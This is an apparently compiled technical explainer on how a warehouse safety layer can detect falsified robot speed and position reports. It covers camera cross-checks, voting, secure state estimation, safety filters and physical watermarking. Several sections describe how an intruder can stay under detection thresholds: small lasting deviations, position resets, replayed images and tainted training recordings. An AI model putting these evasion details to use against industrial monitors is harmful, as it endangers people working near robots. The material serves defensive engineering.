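Intel's description allows the safety system to run on a remote server, on the robot, or partly on each. Any of these may work for detecting faults, but to detect falsified reports, the comparison has to run where the robot's controller cannot change it.

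Intel does not hold a patent on the check through this application. The examination record in Prosecution Insights' *Enhanced Robot Safety Perception and Integrity Monitoring* (2026) lists the application as still rejected in May 2026. The position check was in claims 14 to 20, which are no longer under examination. Only claims 1 to 11 and 26 to 34 remain.

Comparing a robot's position with an outside observation is an older idea, but it was often done to correct the robot. The patent *Robot calibration* describes a system that uses a camera and a target to measure how far an arm has strayed as it approaches its work station, then uses the deviation to reset the arm's guidance. A safety layer should record every correction, because a falsification that the system corrects without reporting it never raises an alarm.

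### Asking the robot to make a test movement

Two sources can agree even when something is wrong. *Integrity and Safety Checking for Robots*, a related Intel application by Stoeffler, Scholl and colleagues (2022), lists cases in which comparing duplicate sensors may miss an error. The robot may have stopped, the data link may have frozen, or the motion may be so repetitive that old data look current. An attacker may also have broken into the duplicate system to fabricate a match.

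One proposed check commands the robot to make a small random movement at a chosen time, then looks for that movement in the sensor data. For example, an arm might take an unusual path to its normal target, or reach the target with its joints in a different arrangement. A companion application, *Integrity and Safety Checking for Robots* (2022), compares the robot's observed features with the appearance expected from its known parameters.

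For the example vehicle, the test movement could be a 10 cm swerve, five times the camera's position error. If the swerve appears in the images, the camera is probably not showing an old recording. Seeing the swerve doesn't prove that the vehicle's reports are true, because an altered controller can obey the command and still hide the vehicle's true speed. The speed comparison is therefore still needed alongside this test.

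### Power and sound

A robot's motion also affects how much electricity it uses and how it sounds. Pu, He and colleagues (2020) used power measurements to detect replay attacks on industrial arms, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses an arm's sound. *ViSTR-GP* cites both as ways to check a robot's data against signals that are hard for an intruder to fake because they come from outside the production network. It also lists extra hardware and sensitivity to noise among their drawbacks, and describes power monitoring as intrusive to install. The paper does not test its own camera method against either.

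When a robot arm repeats one task, a power meter on its supply cable records nearly the same curve in every cycle. If the reported angles describe the normal movement but the motors speed up at a different moment, the curve will differ from the usual one. The meter still works when a person or a pallet blocks the camera's view of the arm.

Power is less useful for the example vehicle. At a steady speed on a level floor, its motors mainly overcome rolling resistance, and the mechanical power is that force times the speed. Going from 0.28 to 0.40 m/s raises the power by 43%. Loading a 100 kg vehicle with 43 kg of bins has the same effect, because rolling resistance grows with weight. The safety layer therefore needs the load as well as the power reading to calculate the speed. The vehicle also runs on a battery, so the meter has to be on board and needs its own link to the safety layer.

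Sound depends more directly on speed, since the whine of a motor and its gears rises in pitch as they turn faster. The small falsification would raise the pitch by about half an octave, which should be easy to measure near a single vehicle in a quiet room. In a warehouse, the microphone would also pick up other vehicles nearby, and their sounds would have to be separated. Like an encoder reading, the pitch depends on how fast the motor turns, not how fast the vehicle moves across the floor, so it cannot reveal a slide with locked wheels.

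*ViSTR-GP* suggests combining camera data with motor current measurements. An intruder would then have to falsify two different kinds of signal and make both fit the reported motion.

### Robots that observe one another

Robots can also act as outside observers for each other. A vehicle with a laser scanner can measure the distance to another vehicle several times a second and calculate how fast it is moving. This works in places without cameras, but only when two vehicles meet.

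*Resilience of Multi-Robot Systems to Physical Masquerade Attacks* (Wardega, Tron and Li, 2019) considers a compromised robot that pretends to follow its route while heading for a forbidden area. The method plans all the routes so that robots come into view of one another at set times. The compromised robot cannot make its detour without missing one of these meetings, which raises the alarm.

Vehicles are not observed between scheduled meetings, which limits how well this method can check speed. If a vehicle meets another once a minute, it can drive at 1.0 m/s for part of that minute, wait, and still arrive on time. A vehicle that reports accurately but stops for a pedestrian will miss its meeting and cause a false alarm. Scheduled observation is therefore better for checking where a robot has been than for enforcing a speed limit near people.

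The observing robot must also know its own motion. A scanner measures relative speed, so a vehicle that drives at 0.40 m/s but measures its own speed as 0.28 m/s will misjudge the speed of everything around it by 0.12 m/s. A neighbour's correct report could then appear false. A parked vehicle is a better observer, provided its wheel and scanner readings confirm that it is standing still.

Independent observations are harder to get in a fleet of identical robots. A flaw in their shared software, such as the one Universal Robots disclosed in 2026, may let an intruder take over both the observing robot and the one it observes, and make their reports agree. Robots of different makes are less likely to share a flaw, but they may still depend on the same fleet computer.

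### Traffic cameras and GPS reports

Navigation services estimate congestion from the positions and speeds that phones report, and people have misled them several times. In 2014, students simulated many phones to make the navigation app Waze display a traffic jam that did not exist. In 2020, an artist moved dozens of real phones along a street at walking pace until Google Maps showed it as congested. Each of those phones may have reported its speed correctly, but Google Maps treated the phones as cars. A camera would have shown that the road was almost empty.

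*Digital Eyes on the Road*, a 2026 Columbia University study by Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, compared New York's street cameras with a commercial traffic feed based on GPS. The cameras gave a vehicle count every 15 seconds from images of only 352 by 240 pixels, while the feed gave current speed as a fraction of the speed on a clear road. The team couldn't subtract a speed ratio from a vehicle count, so it learned how the two normally varied together at each camera and used the deviation from that pattern as the residual.

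To detect lasting deviations, the software uses a variant of the cumulative sum that drops old residuals as its time window moves. It counts only residuals in the direction of the suspected attack, where the feed indicates more congestion than the camera shows. It then divides the total by a limit learned for that camera.

The team used real data from 21 to 29 April 2025 and simulated the falsification by adding a constant to the congestion value from 26 April onwards. Adding 0.05 lowers the feed's reported speed by 5% of the clear-road speed, or 2 km/h on a street where traffic normally flows at 40 km/h.

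| Added congestion | Cameras that raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.8% |
| 0.05 | 91.5% |
| 0.10 | about 99% |

These percentages refer to 223 cameras. The team started with 265 and removed 42 with unstable data, some of which could trigger alarms without any falsification. If those 42 counted as failures, the detection rate at 0.05 would be 77%. Removing them also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a new installation, where nobody knows in advance which cameras will produce unstable data.

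The simulated attack lasted up to four days, and the detection rates do not measure how soon each alarm came. Such a system can smooth its data over many minutes, but a safety layer near people cannot wait that long. The study is therefore good evidence that cheap cameras can expose a small, lasting falsification across a city, but it provides little evidence about the fast detection a robot needs.

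To study places without a working camera, Tavori and colleagues also treated each camera in turn as missing and checked whether any of its five nearest neighbours showed heavy traffic when that camera did. At the median camera, the neighbours failed to confirm 3.3% of the busy periods. The paper's headline figure of 96.68% is 100% minus this median, although the abstract presents it as a share of locations. Agreement was poorer near some bridges and tunnels, where the nearest cameras in Manhattan did not record the same traffic.

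In a warehouse, neighbouring cameras can check a vehicle's average speed through a gap in coverage. Suppose 10 m of an aisle is out of view. If the vehicle is travelling at its reported speed of 0.28 m/s, it should reappear after 36 seconds, but if it is actually travelling at 0.40 m/s, it will reappear after 25. The 11-second difference is easy to detect, even with poorly synchronised cameras. However, the check can't raise an alarm until the vehicle is back in view, and a vehicle that speeds and then waits inside the gap can still reappear on time.

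## Working out which source is false

When the example vehicle reports 0.25 m/s and the ceiling camera measures 1.0 m/s, at least one value is wrong, but the residual of 0.75 m/s does not show which. The report may be false, or the camera track may belong to another vehicle. To find the false source, the safety layer needs more information, such as a third measurement. Otherwise, it needs a rule for acting safely without knowing which source is false.

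### Averaging a true and a false speed

Sensor fusion avoids the question by combining the two values. The usual formula weights each speed by one divided by the square of its expected error:

fused speed = (v_report / σ_report² + v_camera / σ_camera²) / (1 / σ_report² + 1 / σ_camera²)

The report has an error of 0.02 m/s and the camera's half-second speed has an error of 0.057 m/s, so their weights are 2,500 and 308, and the report counts for 89% of the result. In the large falsification, the fused speed is 0.33 m/s while the vehicle drives at 1.0 m/s. The formula gives the fused speed an expected error of 0.019 m/s, which makes it look more accurate than either source, although it is wrong by 0.67 m/s.

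In the small falsification, the fused speed is 0.29 m/s, which is below the limit of 0.3 m/s, so the safety layer would not brake even though the camera alone shows 0.40 m/s. If the robot also sends an estimate of its accuracy, an intruder can give the false value more weight. Claiming an error of 0.005 m/s would lower the fused speed in the large falsification to 0.26 m/s.

The formula assumes that both sources measure the same speed and differ only by random error. A safety layer therefore has to test the residual first and average the two values only if the residual passes. A single half-second chi-square test still misses the small falsification 79% of the time, and the safety layer then averages the values anyway.

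### Voting among three sources

Suppose the vehicle also has an encoder on an unpowered wheel, wired directly to the safety layer, and it reads 0.97 m/s. The simplest vote takes the middle of the three values, which for 0.25, 0.97 and 1.0 m/s is 0.97 m/s. Whatever number the false source reports, the middle value lies between the two correct readings or equals one of them. In general, a vote among 2s + 1 sources can tolerate s false ones.

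Votes count separately only if the sources are independent. If the third value came from a laser scanner connected to an altered controller, the controller could make both onboard values 0.25 m/s, and the camera would be outvoted and treated as faulty. A designer should therefore count everything that passes through one controller as a single vote. A robot with ten onboard sensors on one controller and one ceiling camera then has only two votes, so there is no majority when they disagree.

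### Marzullo's intervals

Correct sensors rarely give exactly the same number, so voting also requires a rule for which values count as agreeing. The computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method in the 1980s that uses intervals instead of single numbers. The Network Time Protocol uses a modified version to reject wrong clocks.

Each sensor gives an interval that contains the true value if the sensor works. If at most s of n sensors are false, the true value must lie in at least n − s of the intervals. The method finds all values that meet this condition and returns the range from the lowest to the highest.

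In the following example, each interval extends three standard deviations on either side of the reading, and at most one of the three sensors is false. The unpowered wheel reads 0.97 m/s in the large falsification and 0.41 m/s in the small one.

| | Large falsification | Small falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.19 to 0.31 m/s | 0.22 to 0.34 m/s |
| Ceiling camera, 0.5 s window | 0.83 to 1.17 m/s | 0.23 to 0.57 m/s |
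| Unpowered wheel | 0.91 to 1.03 m/s | 0.35 to 0.47 m/s |
| Result | 0.91 to 1.03 m/s | 0.23 to 0.47 m/s |

In the large falsification, the report's interval overlaps neither of the others, so the report is false. In the small one, the report's interval doesn't overlap the wheel's, but the camera's wide interval overlaps both, so the method detects a disagreement without identifying its cause.

A one-second window narrows the camera's interval to between 0.32 and 0.48 m/s. This still overlaps both of the other intervals, so it doesn't show which sensor is false, but it narrows the range of possible speeds to 0.32 to 0.47 m/s. Every speed in that range is above the limit, so the safety layer should brake regardless of which sensor is false.

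The method assumes that the intervals from honest sources contain the true value. If errors are normally distributed, an interval extending three standard deviations either side of the reading misses the true value in 0.27% of readings, or about once every 37 seconds at ten independent readings a second. Wider intervals miss less often but make a false report more likely to overlap with the others.

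### How many false sensors a robot can tolerate

Voting and intervals compare measurements of the same quantity. Secure state estimation extends the idea to sensors that measure different quantities, as many robot sensors do. The state is the set of values that describe the robot's motion, here its position and speed along an aisle. A group of sensors determines the state if their recent readings, the commands and the equations of motion leave only one possible state. A camera can determine the state alone because successive positions give the speed, but an encoder can't because it doesn't show where the robot started.

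Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, did early work on recovering a system's state when some sensors are false. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, give the current form of the condition for recovering it. They assume that the attacker knows the whole system and can choose any false values for up to s sensors, but cannot switch to other sensors. The system can then always recover its true state if and only if the remaining sensors still determine that state no matter which 2s sensors are removed.

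Out of p sensors, the system searches for a group of p − s whose readings are consistent with one another and with the equations of motion. At least one such group exists, because at least p − s sensors are correct. Any group of that size may include up to s false sensors, so at least p − 2s of its sensors are correct, which is where the number 2s comes from. If those correct sensors are enough to determine the state, the group's readings can be consistent only with the true state.

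Suppose a ceiling camera and a laser scanner measure the vehicle's position, an encoder measures its speed, and one of the three sensors may be false. If the camera and scanner positions always differ by 2 m, they imply the same speed, so the encoder reading matches both and cannot show which position is right. The condition fails because removing the camera and the scanner leaves only the encoder, which does not give position. Replacing the encoder with a third position sensor would satisfy the condition. If the safety layer needs only the speed, the original three sensors are enough, since each provides it.

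Tan and colleagues also describe what remains possible with fewer sensors:

| The remaining sensors determine the state after removing | What the system can learn with s false sensors |
|---|---|
| Any 2s sensors | The true state |
| Any s sensors, but not any 2s | A finite list of possible states that includes the true one |
| Not even any s sensors | Possibly nothing, since the attack may be undetectable |

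Detecting a false sensor therefore takes less redundancy than correcting for it. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) uses the weaker condition, the removal of any s sensors, because its aim is detection. Its monitor computes on encrypted readings without a decryption key, so the method modifies the encryption to reveal a residual.

These results apply to sensors without measurement noise. The search can also be slow. Finding one false sensor among three requires checking three groups, but finding five among twenty can require checking as many as 15,504. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast in every case as the number of sensors grows.

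### Which faults a set of tests can tell apart

Engineers can also study the problem as a graph. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted this approach from research on computers with many processors. Each point in the graph is a sensor or a piece of software, and each arrow is a pass-or-fail test that one point runs on another. The theory assumes that a working point always returns the right result, while a faulty one may return either pass or fail.

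For the vehicle's three speed sources, with at most one of them false and every comparison correct, the pattern of results identifies the culprit:

| Report and camera | Report and wheel | Camera and wheel | False source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | None |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Report |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Camera |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Wheel |

To identify any combination of up to k faults, the graph needs at least 2k + 1 points, and at least k others must test each point. Large groups of points must also test enough points outside the group. If the camera checks the report and the wheel but nothing checks the camera, a faulty camera can make a correct report look false.

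Real comparisons also have thresholds, so they sometimes pass when they should fail. In the small falsification above, the report and the wheel disagree while the camera is compatible with both, a pattern that matches no row of the table. Antonante and colleagues plan a probabilistic version, which could handle such unreliable tests.

In tests on randomly generated graphs with 15 points, the software identified all the faults when there were five or fewer, the theoretical limit for those graphs. With more than five, it still detected that something was wrong but was less accurate at naming the faulty points.

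In a driving simulation, researchers corrupted a car's GPS readings for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time and compared the GPS position, the IMU readings and the fused position. The software detected every fault but correctly identified the faulty outputs only 46.43% of the time. The false GPS readings had also corrupted the fused position, so there were two faults in a graph that could identify only one. A fused estimate should therefore not count as independent evidence against the sensors that feed it.

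The figure of 46.43% was already an improvement, because the software never identified the false sources when it compared outputs only at a single moment. Adding comparisons between successive moments let it identify some of them, since a car's position cannot change arbitrarily in a fraction of a second. However, each moment adds its own points to the graph, so a source that stays false counts as a fault at every moment. These comparisons are therefore more useful against brief faults than against a vehicle that misreports its speed for minutes.

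### Physical motion in place of an honest majority

Guo and colleagues claim that their detector, which runs a separate filter for each sensor it might treat as correct, does not need most sensors to be correct. They describe a robot with three sensors, two of which give false readings that match each other. A majority vote would identify the correct sensor as the false one. The motion predicted from the robot's commands matches the correct sensor's readings, so their detector identifies the other two as false.

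This reasoning replaces the majority with other assumptions:

- At least one sensor is correct.
- Nobody has altered the planner that issues the commands.
- The equations of motion and the usual size of the errors are known.
- The estimate of the robot's position was correct before the attack.

The example also requires the wheels to follow the planner's commands. But the detector is meant to catch altered wheel commands too, and in that case the speed predicted from the planner's commands is wrong. Suppose the planner commands 0.25 m/s, altered motor electronics drive the vehicle at 1.0 m/s, and the encoder and laser scanner both falsely show 0.25 m/s. Only the camera shows 1.0 m/s, and the prediction matches the two false sensors.

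These data could mean either that the wheels are too fast and two sensors are false, or that the whole vehicle is working and the camera is false. In the 2018 derivation by Guo and colleagues, each filter's score depends only on the sensors that the filter treats as correct. This is an advantage over voting, because the two false sensors gain nothing by agreeing. But the score cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because each filter first corrects for a possible error in the wheel speeds. The detector still raises an alarm, but it may identify the wrong source as false.

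Secure state estimation leads to the same conclusion. Identifying two false sensors in every case requires that the state can still be determined after removing any four sensors. The robot has only three, so no method can identify which two are false against every possible falsification. Detection is still possible because any one sensor is enough to determine the state. The laboratory tests do not contradict this, because most of the false values did not fit any possible wheel motion.

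The claim therefore holds for detecting false values, but for identifying which source is false only when those values violate the equations of motion. An intruder who knows the equations can choose false values that satisfy them.

### Acting on the most dangerous credible value

A safety layer can act before anyone has worked out which source is false. If the camera shows 1.0 m/s and every sensor on the vehicle shows 0.25 m/s, the safety layer can assume 1.0 m/s and brake, as long as the camera's value is credible. A value is credible if it is physically possible and its source has passed its own checks, for example if the camera could read the vehicle's marker.

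The most dangerous value depends on the decision. It is the highest speed when checking a speed limit, the closest position when checking the distance to a person, and the lowest speed of the vehicle in front when one vehicle follows another.

This rule causes more stops than a vote because each additional source is another possible cause of a false stop. If the vehicle is actually driving at 0.28 m/s, random error pushes the camera's half-second speed above 0.30 m/s in about 36% of tests, so the safety layer would brake almost constantly. Raising the camera's alarm limit to 0.43 m/s reduces this to about 0.4% of tests, but a vehicle driving at 0.40 m/s would then trigger the alarm in only 30% of tests.

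An intruder can also exploit the rule by falsifying the camera data so that every vehicle seems too fast, which would stop the whole warehouse. In a vote among three independent sources, the other two would outvote the camera. Near people, however, an unnecessary stop is usually better than a missed one, provided that stopping is safe.

Antonante and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which their software flagged severe disagreements about obstacles in a car's lane, which could trigger an emergency stop. None of these alarms was false in clear daytime weather, but 8.47% were false in rain, because the car's software sometimes mistook wet road for an obstacle. The paper describes this figure as a share of tests, but it is more likely to be a share of the severe alarms, because the false and correct percentages add up to 100 in each type of weather and traffic.

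### Safety filters that work with false sensors

Stopping is the simplest cautious response, but a robot can sometimes keep moving safely before the false source is identified. A safety filter changes a command only when the command would be unsafe, and an ordinary filter needs the robot's state to determine this. The filter in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the list of possible states from secure state estimation. It searches for the command closest to the planned one that is safe for every state on the list.

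In a simple form, the safety condition for each state is

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

Here h could be the distance to a forbidden area, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of that distance the robot may cover in one step. Suppose γ is 0.1, and one sensor puts the robot 1.0 m from the area while another puts it 0.4 m away. The first reading would allow the robot to move 10 cm closer in the next step, and the second only 4 cm. The filter allows 4 cm, so it applies the cautious rule without necessarily stopping the robot.

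The team simulated a vehicle with five measurements: two position coordinates, the distance and direction from a fixed point, and the heading. The attacker falsified both coordinates, calculating them from a simulated drive that began with a different heading so that they agreed with each other and with the equations of motion. The remote controller received only these coordinates, which showed a normal path while the vehicle left its permitted strip. With the filter, the vehicle stayed inside the strip, and its commands were changed only near the edge.

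This guarantee has two conditions that matter in a warehouse. First, there must be a command that is safe for every possible state, which designers generally cannot verify in advance when the sensors leave more than one possibility. Second, the sensors must suit the way the vehicle moves. In the simulation, any three of the five measurements determine the state unless the vehicle stands still or always drives parallel to one of the map's axes. Warehouse vehicles do both, so they would need a different set of sensors.

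In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested a related design on a real drone that had to stay within 3 m of the centre of a square area along each axis. The filter received two copies of each position and speed value, and the team falsified one copy of one position coordinate. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the area when the false value was fixed at 2.5 m, set to a quarter of the true value, or shifted by 1.5 m. With the new filter, the drone returned to the area in all three cases.

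After the shift, however, the drone stayed further from one edge than necessary, probably because a constant shift in position does not affect the speed. The false position therefore fitted the speed readings as well as the true one did, and the filter had to allow for both. A position scaled to a quarter, by contrast, changes at a quarter of the true speed, so it conflicts with the speed readings and the filter can reject it. When no command was safe for every possible state, the software made the drone stop and hover.

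Both copies came from the same position estimate, so the experiment did not test independent sensors. The filter, the planner and the program that falsified the data all ran on the same onboard computer. The flights therefore show that the filter can handle a false value, but not that it would keep working if an intruder controlled that computer.

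## Falsified reports that a cross-check can miss

Voting and safety filters rely on disagreement between sources, but some falsified reports produce no disagreement, or one too small to trigger an alarm. The falsification may be small, one intrusion may have altered both sources, or there may have been no independent source observing the vehicle. The safety layer may also have learned what is normal from false data. An installer can calculate or test each of these limits in advance.

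### The largest unnoticed deviation

The largest unnoticed deviation is the biggest lasting difference between reported and real speed that a test leaves below its threshold. For an example vehicle that reports 0.28 m/s, the tests described earlier have these limits:

| Test | Largest unnoticed deviation | Real speed | Braking distance, against the report | False alarms if tests are independent |
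|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 0.5 s window | 0.168 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 2.6 times | 180 an hour |
| One test, 1 s window | 0.097 m/s | 0.38 m/s | 1.8 times | 180 an hour |
| Cumulative sum, 0.5 s window | 0.074 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 1.6 times | One every few days |

For the single tests, the deviation equals the alarm limit. Random error pushes a difference of that size over the limit in half of all tests, so only smaller differences usually go unnoticed. For the cumulative sum, the deviation is the difference at which the running total starts to climb on average.

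The table follows a method that Urbina and colleagues proposed for comparing detectors. The method assumes an intruder who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below the threshold. Because no detector catches this intruder, the method compares how much harm the intruder can do per unit of time under each detector, with every detector set to the same average time between false alarms. Researchers usually measure the share of attacks that a detector catches, which depends on the attacks they try.

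One tank in their water treatment plant had its high-water mark at 0.8 m and overflowed at 1.1 m, so a hidden difference of 0.3 m between the reported and actual levels was enough to spill water. A test without memory allowed this unless its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative sum prevented it at a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average. The team measured this average in an eight-hour run without attacks, so it rests on only about three false alarms.

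A more accurate model of the process also limited the harm. In the acidity tests, when the detector used a linear model, undetected falsification took less than three minutes to bring the water below pH 5, which damages the plant's filters. With the most detailed nonlinear model it took more than five minutes, but no model prevented the drop indefinitely.

A warehouse operator can also make the vehicle brake at a lower reported speed, to allow for the deviation that a test misses. With the one-second test, braking whenever the reported speed exceeds 0.20 m/s keeps the real speed at or below about 0.30 m/s, but the vehicle then has to drive a third more slowly near people.

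### Position gaps and resets

A lasting difference of 0.05 m/s passes the one-second speed test about 91% of the time and is too small to make the cumulative sum climb. But if the vehicle calculates its reported position from the false speed, that position falls behind by 5 cm every second. The gap exceeds a 10 cm threshold after two seconds and a 40 cm threshold after eight.

The position check works only if the gap can keep growing. Many robots regularly correct their odometry with a laser scan or a floor marker, and each correction resets the gap to zero. If the vehicle resets its position every five seconds, the gap never exceeds 25 cm, so it never reaches the 40 cm alarm threshold.

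The remedy is to add up the corrections. Over a minute, twelve corrections of 25 cm in the same direction make 3 m. If a vehicle's reports are not falsified and its corrections are typically 5 cm in random directions, twelve of them add up to about 17 cm. A wheel radius that is wrong by 2% produces corrections in a constant direction, but at 0.28 m/s they come to only about 34 cm a minute. An alarm limit of 1 m a minute would separate the falsified reports from the other two cases.

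The safety layer does not need the controller to signal its resets. At a reported 0.28 m/s, the vehicle should advance 1.40 m in five seconds. If its reported position advances 1.65 m, the reported speed and position are inconsistent. The safety layer can also compare the distance the camera measures with the distance calculated from the reported speeds, without using the reported position.

### Sources that fail together

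Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold helps against an intruder who controls every sensor and actuator. In data from a large water utility, they found that comparing related signals limited undetected falsification better than checking each signal alone, but they assumed the intruder could alter only one of the signals.

To check whether a warehouse meets this assumption, an installer can list everything the robot's report passes through on its way to the safety layer, then do the same for the camera's measurement. Anything on both lists could make the two sources fail together.

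| Shared item | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network switch | Unplug it and see whether both sources stop | A separate cable from the camera to the safety layer |
| Clock server | Compare its time with a clock inside the safety layer | Time each source with the safety layer's own clock |
| Calibration file | Recalculate the positions of hand-measured floor points | Store the file where the robot's software cannot write |
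| Administrator account | Try to log in to the camera with the robot's account | Separate accounts, held by different people |

The clock matters because speed is distance divided by time. If the camera's clock runs 10% fast, every speed it measures is 9% too low. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than 0.01%, so checking the camera's clock against even a cheap quartz clock inside the safety layer would reveal the error.

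The list should come from measured network traffic as well as the installation drawings. Sabouri describes a connection service, revealed in 2025, that kept Unitree's four-legged robots permanently linked to the manufacturer's servers and may have allowed access without the operator's knowledge. Robots may also share credentials, which is as damaging as a shared software flaw when the robots observe one another. According to Sabouri, Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic key, while Unitree robots have had credential weaknesses that affected whole fleets.

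### Checking the camera feed

A falsified camera feed can agree with a falsified report. In the simplest case, an intruder replays old images. Signed timestamps help against this. The camera signs each image together with the time it was taken, and the safety layer rejects any image older than, say, 0.2 seconds. A vehicle at 1.0 m/s moves 20 cm in that time. As with signed reports, this does not help if the intruder has broken into the device that holds the key.

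A small lamp in the camera's view provides a check that does not depend on the key. The safety layer switches the lamp on or off at random once a second and looks for the same pattern in the images. An old recording has a one-in-two chance of matching each setting, so the chance of matching ten in a row is about one in a thousand. A match shows that the part of the image around the lamp is current, but someone could still have altered the part that shows the vehicle.

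A second camera helps more against faults than against intrusions. If each camera is unavailable 5% of the time and the outages are independent, both are unavailable only 0.25% of the time. If they share a network switch that fails 1% of the time, both are unavailable about 1.2% of the time, and a third camera on the same switch would barely reduce that. Likewise, two cameras that share an administrator account count as one source against an intruder who has that account.

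### When the camera does not observe the vehicle

A missing measurement produces no residual, and software can easily treat this as agreement. The safety layer therefore needs a maximum age for the last camera fix. Once the fix is older than that, the safety layer should treat the speed as unknown and calculate the separation distance using the vehicle's top speed. At a top speed of 1.5 m/s, a vehicle out of view for two seconds could be anywhere within 3 m of its last observed position.

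To measure coverage, an installer can drive a marked vehicle through every aisle and record each image in which the software reads the marker. The installer should also record the longest gap and its location, because an average over the whole floor is not enough. A marker that is readable 99% of the time may be missing from isolated images, which hardly matters, or it may disappear for 36 seconds of every hour behind the same stack of pallets. The installer should repeat the test whenever someone moves the shelves.

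The best remedy depends on the cause of the gap. If a stack of pallets blocks the view, a second camera at a different angle can cover the floor behind it. Where no camera can cover the floor, the encoder on the unpowered wheel can measure the robot's speed as it crosses the gap. The operator can also keep people out of the uncovered area.

An installer should also test for swapped identities by hiding the vehicles' markers from the tracking software and using them only to check the identities it assigns. At 200 passings a day, one swap in 1,000 passings means a swap about every five days. After two vehicles pass, the safety layer should treat both identities as unknown until it reads a marker again.

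### Learning normal behaviour from false data

*ViSTR-GP* argues that detectors trained on examples of attacks have difficulty recognising manipulations unlike those examples, so it learns only from normal cycles. Any detector that learns only from normal cycles depends on clean recordings of them.

Suppose the installer sets the one-second threshold from recorded residuals, and a tenth of the recordings contain the small falsification, which hides 0.12 m/s.

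| | Clean recordings | One tenth falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Average residual | 0 | 0.012 m/s |
| Standard deviation | 0.035 m/s | 0.050 m/s |
| Upper alarm limit | 0.097 m/s | 0.152 m/s |
| Small falsification caught | 74% of tests | 18% of tests |

If all the recordings contain a residual of 0.12 m/s, the safety layer treats that residual as normal. The falsified reports then trigger alarms no more often than correct ones should, while a vehicle that starts reporting correctly triggers an alarm in 74% of tests. If alarms suddenly become more frequent after a repair or a software update, staff should check the old recordings before they adjust the threshold.

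The installer can compare the recorded spread with the value calculated from the known sensor errors. Here, a spread of 0.050 m/s against an expected 0.035 m/s would justify looking for the cause. This comparison misses a falsification that is present throughout the recordings, because a constant difference does not widen the spread. The installer can detect it with a tape measure and a stopwatch. The vehicle needs 17.9 seconds to cover a marked 5 m at 0.28 m/s, but only 12.5 seconds at 0.40 m/s. The installer should run this test both before and after the recordings.

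### Physical watermarking

Physical watermarking tests whether measurements of the vehicle's motion are current, as the lamp does for images. The checker adds small random changes to the motor commands and looks for their effect in the measurements. A replayed recording contains the effects of earlier changes, so it does not match the current ones. In their survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, Liu, Mo and Johansson trace the idea to work by Mo and Sinopoli. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares a replay attack to intruders replaying old security video while they break in.

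Watermarking is a form of active detection. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive checks can fail against an intruder who knows the system's model and can access some of its inputs and outputs.

Suppose the safety layer adds a new random speed change to the example vehicle's command every second. The changes average zero and have standard deviation w. The safety layer predicts the camera speed from the complete command, including the change, and calculates z, the squared residual divided by its normal variance σ². With genuine images, z averages 1. With replayed images, the formula in the survey reduces to

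average z = 1 + 2w² / σ²

if the vehicle reaches each new speed almost at once. The factor of 2 appears because the prediction contains a change that is missing from the recording, and the recording contains an old change that is missing from the prediction. The safety layer adds up z over several seconds and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a chi-square threshold.

With σ = 0.035 m/s and a false-alarm probability of 0.5% for each sum, two sizes of watermark give these results:

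| Watermark w | Average z during replay | Time to catch about 90% of replays | Highest target speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m/s | 1.7 | 2 minutes | 0.26 m/s |
| 0.05 m/s | 5.2 | 10 seconds | 0.20 m/s |

The last column subtracts two standard deviations of the watermark from the speed limit of 0.3 m/s, so that the random changes seldom push the vehicle over the limit. Fast detection therefore requires the vehicle to drive noticeably slower.

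Control engineers measure the loss of control quality with a cost that combines deviations from the target and control effort. For a single command, the watermark raises this cost by

extra cost = (V + B²S) · w²

V is the weight given to control effort, B describes how strongly a command changes the vehicle's state, and S is the future cost of a deviation. Both the extra cost and the increase in z grow with w², so a watermark of a given type cannot improve detection without increasing the cost. The survey describes ways to choose the pattern of changes that gives the best detection for a given cost.

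Porter and colleagues tested a watermark on their Segway platform, and it exposed an attack that the ordinary detectors had missed. They describe the loss of performance as imperceptible. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) extends the method to vehicles that turn and change speed. In the experiments, a one-tenth-scale rover drove on a 38.8 m track at up to 1.8 m/s, and the watermark test detected a replay attack that began after 15 seconds. Each study tested one vehicle in a laboratory, so they do not show how the method would perform among bins, pallets and uneven loads.

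### What watermarking assumes

The basic method assumes a linear system in steady operation, with known parameters and normally distributed errors, so the safety layer needs to know the example vehicle's load. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) instead estimates the parameters during operation. Like any other learned model, it assumes that no attack takes place while it is learning.

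The watermark must also remain unknown to whoever falsifies the measurement. An altered controller receives the watermark along with the commands, so finding it in the robot's own reports does not show that they are true. Finding it in the camera images is better evidence, provided that the intruder has no access to the camera feed. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) reexamined the method's security in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*. They found that it fails against intruders who learn how the system behaves, according to the survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson.

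Another version, which does not affect the vehicle's motion, uses a filter at each sensor to change the readings before transmission and a matching filter at the receiver to restore them. Both filters change their settings at agreed times, so a replayed recording made under old settings comes out distorted. This does not reduce control quality while the filters stay synchronized, but like a signed timestamp, it protects only the path after the sensor.

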